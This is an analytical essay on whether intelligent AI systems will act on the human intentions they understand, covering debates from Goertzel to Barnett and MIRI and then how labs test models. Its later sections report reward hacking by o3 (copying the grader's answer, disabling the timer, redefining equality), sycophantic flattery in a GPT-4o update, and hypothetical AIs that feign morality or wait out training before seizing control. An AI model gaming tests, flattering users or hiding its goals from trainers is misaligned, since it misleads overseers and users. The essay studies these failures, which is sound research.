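Ben Goertzel thought that a clever planner with a fixed goal was a poor description of real minds. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, drew on David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's work on "open-ended intelligence", in which many interacting parts become better coordinated without any goal set in advance. A growing child, for example, develops new interests as well as getting better at pursuing the ones it had as a baby. Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". Goertzel therefore found it very unlikely that a mind could develop to a superhuman level and still organise itself around something as stupid as paperclips.

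This may well be how human minds work, but Armstrong's narrower thesis is about which agents can exist, and an account of how some minds develop does not rule out others. Goals that develop also need not become good for people. Goertzel himself agreed that an AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up pursuing different ones. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictured goals as changing over time and eventually settling. They might settle almost anywhere, always in the same place, or in one of a limited number of places. In the last case, designers would have less freedom than Bostrom's thesis suggests, but they would still have to choose starting goals that led to a good result.

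Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, made a similar argument about language models. Human writers mostly recommend things their readers will find acceptable, so a model that learns to predict their writing picks up values along with facts. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will suggest machinery and cheap materials, but not using people as raw material. Heylighen thought these values also make the model more intelligent, because they help it pick out the few relevant ideas from an enormous number of possible ones. An agent that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have to consider more obstacles, from termites to sunspots, than any computer could get through.

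The point about endless lists would also rule out chess programs that play only to win. These programs can't examine every possible game, so they concentrate their search on promising moves. A planner with a terrible goal could narrow its search in the same way. The point about human writing is stronger, but it applies to only one way of building AI, and people also write propaganda and instructions for fraud. Heylighen accepted that training could spoil the result. He warned that pushing a model hard towards one measurable target would encourage reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its developers intended.

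### Petersen's argument from learning

The philosopher Steve Petersen accepted much of what Bostrom said but tried to show that a superintelligence might be ethical anyway. He began by asking whether a staple counts as a paperclip, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. He argued that programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so a machine with even a slightly abstract goal would have to learn what its goal was.

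Petersen argued that a machine could learn a final goal by aiming for coherence. It would adjust its beliefs, plans and rough aims until they fitted together, much as people do when they work out what they really want. This was a response to the objection that the machine would need a standard for telling whether it had learned the right goal, and that this standard would seem to be its real final goal.

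He then extended this reasoning to other people. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves, or they will undo its plans. Since anyone can copy software, a machine would see no sharp difference between its own future self and a descendant with the same goal. It would likewise see its human designers as earlier participants in the same project, and would learn from them that they wanted useful paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's, so the machine would end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere. Petersen thought this was plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

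The later steps are much less convincing than the earlier ones. A machine could study its designers' intentions to learn what "paperclip" means without adopting any of their other aims, and whether understanding leads to caring is a separate dispute. Petersen also took seriously the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn and the argument would not apply. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. The other 70% includes cases where they turn out well because somebody worked to make them so.

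### From possible to likely

These objections give reasons to think that highly intelligent agents with terrible goals might be rare, but none of them rules such agents out. The orthogonality thesis has almost no bearing on how rare they are, which is why Goertzel complained about the words "in principle". He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and that nobody worries about it.

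*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims that people call the orthogonality thesis. The weakest is that almost any pairing of intelligence and motives is possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The strongest is that we can infer almost nothing about an AI's motives from its intelligence, so a friendly AI is extremely unlikely. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that there was little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility. The samples are tiny, and both polls had other problems. Some people may have misread the "no relationship" option in the first, and the author thought that an early comment on the second had discouraged people from choosing one of the answers.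 But the confusion is easy to find in published work too. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, inferred from the thesis that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically". That is correct if it means that intelligence doesn't guarantee beneficial goals, but a prediction about what engineers will produce needs evidence about engineers.

People sometimes argue that an AI indifferent to humans is likely, not just possible, because only a tiny fraction of possible minds would care about humans, so a mind picked at random almost certainly wouldn't. Goertzel accepted that such minds are a tiny fraction but replied that people design and teach minds rather than picking them at random. Similarly, almost no random string of letters makes a sentence, but most of the strings that people publish do. This comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for AI developers,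 because a writer can check a sentence by reading it, and nobody can yet check a large neural network's goals that directly.

The record of human scientists illustrates the difference between the two kinds of claim. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, which is evidence of a tendency among humans. The tendency has exceptions, such as the physicist Philipp Lenard, a committed Nazi, whom Armstrong included in a list of scientists who did terrible things or held terrible views.

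Two properties can be logically independent and still occur together nearly every time. Natural gas is mostly methane, which burns but has no smell. Kitchen gas nearly always smells because suppliers add a sulphur compound so that people will notice leaks. Someone who has only come across gas in kitchens can reasonably rely on smelling it there. Relying on smell could be fatal in a coal mine, where methane seeps out of the rock without the additive.

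How often capable AI systems have good goals depends on how developers train them, what customers will pay for and whether the training still works as the systems become more capable. Karnofsky's argument from Watson and Siri was about what programmers are likely to produce, so the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible, does not refute it. Well-behaved products do not refute the thesis either, and they are weak evidence about systems built differently.

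## Whether a system that understands what people want will act on it

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Richard Loosemore replied in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence" that logic alone rules out this kind of superintelligence, because a machine that misread its instructions so badly would be too confused about the world to have become powerful.

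If he was right, building an intelligent machine would also solve a good part of the Friendliness problem, because the machine would know what its makers meant and act accordingly. The Institute's defenders replied that a machine can know what people want and still do something else.

### The dopamine drip

To overpower humanity, a machine would have to get many things right, including how to aim a weapon, how much current its circuits could take, and what people would do when they tried to unplug it. Loosemore thought the facts about happiness were no harder to learn. Human literature is full of evidence that people want a say in what makes them happy, that they change their minds about it, and that they sometimes want other things more than happiness. He asked why a machine that had mastered every other subject would fail at this one.

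Hibbard had made much the same objection in his 2006 exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. Once powerful enough, the AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network classified those as smiles too. Hibbard answered that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

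Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard. Yudkowsky had complained that people like Hibbard imagine a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. Loosemore replied that no ghost is needed, because programmers could add code that compares the AI's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such checks an extremely good idea, but had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so most fully by rewiring their brains.

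Loosemore asked why an AI ordered to consult people before acting would rewire them first. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he accused Yudkowsky of tacitly assuming that efficiency would be the machine's highest priority, when designers could just as easily rank it far lower.

The two men were picturing different kinds of check. If the check is a rule that the AI does nothing until the programmers approve, then rewiring the programmers also needs their approval, and Loosemore is right. But if the check is a score, such as how satisfied the programmers are, the AI can raise it by rewiring them. The rule is the better design, though somebody still has to write code that distinguishes real approval from approval the AI got by misleading people. Loosemore showed that careful designers could block this particular disaster, but he still had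 to show that an intelligent machine would avoid it if they didn't.

### The charge of infallibility

Loosemore thought he could show this too. He accused the people who predicted such disasters of assuming that an AI would never question its own conclusions, and he called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argued that a superintelligence would know that abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, that new information overturns old beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop a search before finishing it. Its programmers could therefore tell it that its reasoning sometimes goes wrong and that the drip is an obvious example, and the disaster would happen only if it answered that it didn't care.

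Such a machine would know that it was fallible but act as if it were infallible. Loosemore doubted that a mind with so large a contradiction could work well in every other respect. If it ignored plain evidence of error about the drip, it had probably done the same on other subjects throughout its development, and he could not see how it would have become superintelligent.

He found the doctrine in Muehlhauser and Helm, who had compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power but no common sense and follows precise rules literally. He blamed the doctrine on a design style he called canonical logical AI, which combines symbols that have fixed meanings with a utility function. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and no single piece of code contains the goal.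 He said nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion of the swarm kind already existed, since he thought human brains worked this way.

A reader of the longer version raised the obvious objection. Suppose the programmers write a goal, B001, that they wrongly believe captures benevolence. The AI may well discover their mistake, but it will go on maximising B001 because nothing in its code tells it to prefer what they meant. Loosemore replied that the reader was only repeating the standard story that his paper had refuted.

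The reader had found a real gap, though, because doubting a conclusion is different from doubting a goal. Take an AI that is 99% sure its programmers would hate the drip and can either install it or ask them first. If its utility function measures dopamine, the drip might score 100 and asking might score 10. The 99% never enters the calculation, since the programmers' opinion doesn't change how much dopamine there is. Now suppose the utility function measures how well the outcome fits what the programmers meant, so that the drip scores 100 if they meant it and −1,000 if they did not. The expected utility of the drip is

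0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −989

and asking, which still scores 10, is far better. Both machines have the same beliefs and the same doubts about them. The dopamine machine contains no contradiction, because it never concluded that the drip was what people wanted.

Loosemore's argument works for a machine whose goal refers to something it has to interpret, such as what its makers intended. He also guessed well about design, since the neural networks behind today's language models are much closer to his swarm systems than to his logical AI. But he expected swarm systems to be inherently stable, and the seven billion people he gives as examples are weak support for that, because many of them know exactly what others want and ignore it.

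### Kruel's question about the trend

Alexander Kruel's argument, which had ten steps in its longest form, was closer to Karnofsky's because it started from software people were already using. Kruel argued that an AI able to improve itself to superhuman level is a very small target, and that software doesn't become intelligent by accident. People would therefore have to intend to build a machine that can outwit them, and succeed in writing that intention into it. Taking over the world means hitting many more small targets, which takes intelligence. Humans will design the first such machines and so give them their purposes. It's also easier to build an AI that applies its intelligence to everything than one that stops using it when it reads its instructions. A machine able to take over the world would therefore know what its makers wanted, unless they had set out to confuse it. Kruel concluded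 that nearly all dangerous AIs would be the deliberate work of malicious people.

Kruel put the same argument more simply as a trend. Present software is better than earlier software at understanding and doing what people mean, he argued, and the next generations will be better still. Yet the series is supposed to end with a program that is superhuman at understanding what people mean and catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing it, and Kruel asked what happens in between to cause this.

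Kruel chose ordinary examples. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, needs exact input, and Google Maps needed fairly exact input too. Siri and Watson could handle much looser language. More intelligence would let people be vaguer with Google Maps, which already interpreted requests for directions to McDonald's correctly. Kruel also imagined the first robot able to sit through a school lesson and pass a multiple-choice test on it. The robot might step on somebody's toes, and its makers would have to fix that. He thought it absurd to suppose that it would instead hack the school's wireless network and take over the world.

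The toes are the best part of the example because they show a fault that is small, visible and easy to correct. But they also support what critics told Kruel, that software does what people want because people spend a great deal of time developing and testing each function. A program that learns about the world for itself may come to understand people without that work, but somebody still has to make it act on what it understands.

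Autocorrect sometimes replaces the word a user intended with an embarrassing one. Kruel thought a program that made such blunders would make similar ones in everything it needed to do to gain power. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI with Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that these are blunders only by the user's standard. If a machine's goal were to produce exactly what today's autocorrect produces, more intelligence would not lead it to produce anything else. A goal that people find silly would not spoil the machine's plans the way a false belief about electricity would.

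Yudkowsky described a case where the trend rises and then breaks. An AI gets a reward whenever a person presses a button. While it is too weak to outwit the person, it gets the most reward by behaving well. A smarter version has a reason to claim that training has made it moral, and a much smarter one can take over the button and build more of them. The AI's goal stays the same throughout, so Kruel's last generation could behave differently from the early ones without any fault in the software.

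Kruel answered part of this. He expected an AI's first attempts at deception to be clumsy, and thought people would notice its bad tendencies before it could overpower them. Like Karnofsky's argument, his depends on ability growing slowly. He said he would agree with MIRI about the risk if he believed in a sudden jump from narrow programs to a seed AI.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In 2013, Bensinger wrote the best-known reply to Loosemore and Kruel. He imagined asking a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. In his words, the genie "knows, but doesn't care"; it is not stupid, weak or malicious. Here, an AI "cares" about something only in the sense that it chooses its actions to bring that thing about.

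Bensinger objected to the natural suggestion of programming the AI to do what people mean. Programmers write the goals of the seed AI, which may not yet be able to understand that instruction. They could tell it to adopt Friendliness once it was intelligent enough to understand the word, but they would have to write that order in code too, and the code would have to specify what to look for. The finished superintelligence could explain what they should have written, but they can't consult it before it exists. And if they did find code that made a seed AI care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem of Friendliness.

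He also doubted that teaching a machine the meaning of language was an easier place to begin. He thought meaning might turn out to be ten thousand separate problems, and that a machine might need a detailed account of human values before it could fully understand "be Friendly". Language models have since weakened this part of his argument. Their developers never solved those problems one at a time, and the models learned what such phrases mean from examples.

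Bensinger also thought that small errors would ruin Friendliness much more readily than intelligence. A clumsy AI that is slightly better than people at improving AI can use each improvement to make the next, and its mistakes get corrected along the way because bad designs fail. Nothing similar corrects its values. If an AI is half good and can edit its own morality, it is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good. An AI with slightly wrong goals would also have good reason to keep its intelligence, which helps with nearly every goal, but hardly any reason to repair the goals themselves.

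Ten years later, a critic objected that trainers can correct whatever they choose to test. If half the training examples are about treating people well, the critic argued, training will penalize wrong preferences as much as false beliefs. The reply described an AI that developers train to make diamonds, but that wants to calculate digits of pi. The AI has worked out that its developers want diamonds, so it makes them. Training never corrects its preference, because its behaviour is already what the developers want. The objection is strong against an AI that acts on its wrong preferences during training, but much weaker against one with a reason to wait until training ends.

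Kaj Sotala, who worked for the Singularity Institute, used hunger to explain to Kruel why an AI might not correct its own goals. People get hungry without asking what evolution was trying to achieve, and they stay hungry even if eating wouldn't serve that purpose. Sotala thought an AI would similarly *be* its programming, not a separate interpreter of it. He said that if he discovered he was a robot a scientist had built for some purpose, he would not want to swap his own values for the scientist's.

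Kruel thought the AI was more like a person trying to work out how to obey God's law. This comparison is also a good one, because believers know they may have misread the law and keep studying it out of a desire to obey. An AI that wanted to do what its makers meant would treat its instructions the same way. The question is whether developers can give an AI that desire, and hunger shows that a mind doesn't acquire it just by learning about its own origins.

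### Which comes first, the goal or the understanding

The two sides disagreed about how an AI would get its goal. Bensinger pictured programmers fixing the goal in code while the machine still understood very little, so what it learned later would not change the goal. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, wrote that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", which might not fit human intentions well. Loosemore and Kruel pictured a goal whose details the machine would keep filling in, with people's help, as it learned more.

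Sotala told Kruel that he was trying not to assume that the machine had a utility function, although the dispute is often described in those terms. He thought a machine with many conflicting instincts could also have the wrong ones. It matters more when the machine gets its goal. If it gets one before it knows what a person is, its programmers have to describe human values from scratch, whereas later they may be able to refer to concepts it already has.

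A language model learns concepts such as promises, tact, addiction and happiness during pretraining, and developers then use that knowledge to shape its behaviour. In RLHF, they often build the model that scores answers from a copy of the pretrained one, so what it learned from text affects the scores. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, developers write principles in ordinary English and a model judges answers by them. Bensinger thought a seed AI might be too simple to follow instructions like these, but a pretrained model is sophisticated enough to do so.

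*Constitutional AI Alignment*, an essay that returns to Yudkowsky's arguments about wishes, accepts that an aligned AI has to understand at least one entire human morality. It then points out that language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. People have already described that morality many times over, so no programmer has to write it down, which largely removes one of the old obstacles to alignment.

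*alignment is proven tractable*, a LessWrong post, gives a small example in which a child asks a language model where to find the farm that the family dog went to. A literal-minded genie would start looking for farms, but the model worked out that it should tell the child to ask their parents. The post concludes that developers can now load some human intent into a machine, which makes alignment tractable but not solved.

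Kruel's trend has continued further than many of his opponents expected. Models understand vague requests far better than Siri did, and they usually act on what the user meant. But a model sometimes does something nobody wanted, even though it can identify the action as unwanted when asked. These cases support Bensinger's distinction between understanding what people want and acting on it, though they don't show how often the distinction will matter.

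### Barnett's challenge to MIRI

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company Mechanize, argued that MIRI should have become more optimistic. He said explicitly that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His argument concerned what MIRI called value identification, which falls between understanding values and caring about them. It means obtaining a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is by human standards, in a form that people can inspect and use. An AI that merely understands values doesn't provide this, since it might lie or say nothing.

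Barnett thought a person could describe an outcome to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average human's. He expected later models to do the same for more than text, and offered to bet on it. He did not think this ability would make any AI act on the answers. But he argued that MIRI had expected two difficulties, writing down the right goal and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first had turned out easier than MIRI said.

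Much of his evidence came from MIRI's own illustrations. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. In Yudkowsky's parable about wishes, a person wants their mother out of a building but asks only for her to be further from its centre, so a genie might throw her out instead of carrying her to safety. Both stories are about goals that leave something out, not about a machine that ignores the goal it has.

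Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and they had no reliable way to get anything in there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but were never the main problem. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was responding to. They were also arguing about whether better parts could make alignment work, and the comparison assumes they can't, because no part could ever make a perpetual motion machine work.

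A more useful objection was that a few lines of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that the stranger would be slow, would know little about the situation and would be less intelligent than the AI. A language model that is part of the AI can share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning, so it is much more useful than a stranger, provided the rest of the system acts on its answers.

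The answers also have to stay accurate when a powerful system searches for outcomes that score well. The network in Yudkowsky's smiley-face story might classify every ordinary photograph correctly, but the trouble began when the AI could make things nobody had photographed. Similarly, a model that judges everyday outcomes as well as a person does might give a high score to something bizarre, and a strong enough search would probably find it. Barnett's standard of human-level judgement is reasonable for the cases people normally meet, but meeting it is weaker evidence of accuracy in the cases such a search would turn up.

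Another participant in the discussion argued that good concepts also make bad goals easier to specify. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chances. If human values take 1,010 bits to describe and some bad goal takes 1,000, the odds favour the bad goal by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If the model then comes to understand the world so well that the descriptions shrink to 20 bits and 10 bits, the odds stay the same. Human values could therefore become much easier to describe without becoming any more likely to be what the AI pursues. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities in a real network and training also selects goals by the behaviour they lead to.

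Others questioned Yudkowsky's distinction itself, asking how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have them, since nobody could read its goals. One person who shared MIRI's worries was willing to grant that current models care about what people want. He was concerned with whether they would care robustly, which meant having no competing aims, carrying the right aims into new situations, and keeping them when a much stronger system ran for a long time. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters. This was more productive than arguing over what people had meant in 2008, because his condition could be tested.

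### How far the old argument had to change

Barnett was right that specification had been a larger part of MIRI's public case than its defenders remembered. He suggested this was because MIRI had apparently expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If machines did master language that late, nobody would have time to use their grasp of English to give them good goals. Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language models before AI could match people at science generally, but he denied that poor language ability had ever been a main reason for thinking alignment hard.

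A later reviewer of Barnett's post fairly described the change. Around 2007, people in this circle believed that only a superintelligence could work out human values in a usable form, and that it would kill everyone before anyone could use the result. By 2023, an ordinary product could work out human values approximately, and the predicted catastrophe had not happened. Language models did much less to change Soares's long-standing argument that most of the problem was getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

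A year after his post, Barnett admitted that its careless wording had invited misreading, and restated the point, leaving aside who had said what. In his view, people who theorised about AI safety around 2015 commonly feared a machine that would rigidly pursue a slightly wrong goal to its extreme. He thought this fear was misguided as a description of language models, which he regarded as general AIs, because they usually do what the user meant.

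After Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with that title should be full of evidence and isn't. They also rejected the comparison between training and evolution, because evolution could only select among whole genomes, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters in fine detail. If they are right, Sotala's hunger example is a poor guide to what developers can achieve, because hunger came from a much less precise process. However, finer control helps most with faults that show up in a model's behaviour, and the diamond-making AI showed none for its trainers to correct.

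Barnett and his colleagues also pointed to the steady improvement in safety from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The usual reply is that people get only one try with the first system able to overpower them, and that success with weaker systems doesn't change this. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that an AI could act nice 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome.

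The same page describes a superintelligence that has every human value except a taste for novelty, and so would make people live the same "best" day over and over. It calls this outcome implausible, because engineers who could get that close would almost surely also be able to stop the AI from acting too soon. Such a near miss would be a disaster according to Bensinger's essay, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to miss by much more.

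Shortly before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith took a position between the two camps. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he suggested that an AI with alien motivations might still be reliable enough to use, even in situations unlike its training, and he was more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. But he thought it extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations to stop an AI more intelligent than people from seeking power over them. If developers had to do so with early generations, he wanted them to move quickly to another approach.

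## How capability is judged in systems people use

Karnofsky thought the only way to judge Siri's intelligence was to see how helpful it was. AI companies now run several kinds of tests on a new model before releasing it, and the results sometimes conflict. These conflicts bear on his argument because they can arise only when a company judges a model by more than one standard.

### From a trained model to a release

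OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a release went wrong, describes the process in detail. OpenAI tries many small changes to post-training separately, combines the promising ones into a candidate model, and then has to decide whether the candidate is better than the model people already use.

Automatic benchmarks provide the evidence that is easiest to collect. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking them, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of test programs for code. OpenAI's benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the results as "a proxy" for how useful the model will be. A good score means that the answers match the key, so a model can score well without giving users what they want if the key leaves out something they care about.

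For work with no single right answer, testers can write a checklist. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that compares models, reported results on one such test, GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about 100 professional documents and are graded against 1,275 criteria written by experts. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. A checklist comes closer than an answer key to what a client would want, but it leaves out anything the experts didn't think to include.

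Human preference ratings need no key or checklist. People look at two models' work on the same task and choose the one they prefer, and testers can then turn thousands of these choices into ratings like those of chess players. On the chess scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives an example from a test of interactive 3D scenes, in which human graders' judgements put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271. If these ratings follow the chess scale, graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. The ratings do measure something people want, but only what they can see while comparing the two results.

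OpenAI's own experts also spend a lot of time talking to each candidate model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". They judge whether the answers feel helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Because the experts can object to anything they dislike, they are the closest modern equivalent of Karnofsky's programmers, who ask whether a program's actions seem good overall. But they have time for only a limited number of conversations, and their unease is hard to weigh against test scores.

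Safety evaluations are a separate set of tests. In early 2025, the safety evaluations that could stop a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. The company also tested how its models answered people asking about suicide or health, and checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It measured false statements and deception too, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

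By November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, had sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A high score in these sections is a warning, so the same ability can count both for and against a release. Skill at biology, for example, makes a model look better on a science benchmark but more dangerous in a safety evaluation. These evaluations mostly measure what somebody could do with the model, not whether it does what its user intends.

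The last step is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares it with the existing model using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users bring their own problems, so the test resembles ordinary use of Siri much more than a benchmark does. But a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer when they read it.

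### The update that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Benchmark results for OpenAI's update were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests that decided a release measured it. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it released the update.

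The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after watching early use and reading users' feedback, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

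OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for 30% of the total reward, the scores are

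candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

and training favours candour. If the thumbs count for 50%, the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, and training favours flattery. Nobody has to reward flattery on purpose for this to happen. The A/B test was also poorly placed to catch the fault, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

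"What people want" has at least two meanings. Somebody who asks whether to quit a job may prefer the more encouraging answer and still be worse off for following it. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made it more important to distinguish the answers people prefer from the answers that help them.

### Scoring well by cheating

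Benchmarks can also fail when a model gets the score without doing the task. METR, a research nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, collected examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Many came from o3, a model OpenAI had released that spring.

One task asked o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program compared the result with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program searched the scoring program for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step needed to measure its running time properly, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. In another run, o3 changed what "equal" meant inside the scoring program, so that any comparison with its output came out true.

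METR found that an earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or roughly 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks the model eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program. The true rates may be higher, because when METR compared its two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught.

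METR excludes successful cheating from its capability results when it finds it, because cheating would otherwise make a model look more capable. This partly supports Karnofsky, since the testers could not judge how capable o3 was from its score alone and also had to check whether it had done what they meant. But the correction was needed only because o3 had scored highly without doing what people wanted.

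Loosemore and Kruel expected that a machine that understood people's intentions would act on them. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its actions did fit. Telling it not to cheat also made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. The model planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original instructions and in 19 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, a difference that could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs.

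The answer "no" is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can recognise a mismatch when asked about it without having considered it beforehand. To partly address this, METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on o3's written reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries. METR's staff read the highest-scoring cases and found that o3 had reasoned about the cheat. METR also allowed that o3 might treat these tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. But people who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way.

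Training can reward behavior that nobody meant to reward, even when there is no program to exploit. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model, which scores answers during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI made the habit worse by training further models on their answers. Any reader can see that something is wrong when the answer to an unrelated question mentions goblins.

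Cheating may become harder to see. METR warned that developers who punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also reward any cheating the monitor misses. It therefore preferred to fix the scoring program where possible. If obvious reward hacking disappeared from future models, METR thought testers would need to look more carefully before concluding that developers had solved the problem.

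### Code that passes its tests and code that people accept

A model can also pass a test without cheating and still produce something its users would reject. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR checked the agent's work with the tests that the developers had written for their own versions. The agent could not see these tests.

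The agent passed all the tests on 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready for the project to accept. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make each of these four acceptable, about a third of the time a human took to do the whole task.

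These were rough estimates by METR's staff, who did not maintain the projects. Both projects also had unusually high standards, and METR had used a fairly basic agent. A larger follow-up in March 2026 avoided some of these problems. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

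Maintainers in the follow-up also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. The 24-point gap accounts for this, but the result shows that expert judgement is imprecise even when experts judge work from their own projects. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, which human developers normally get.

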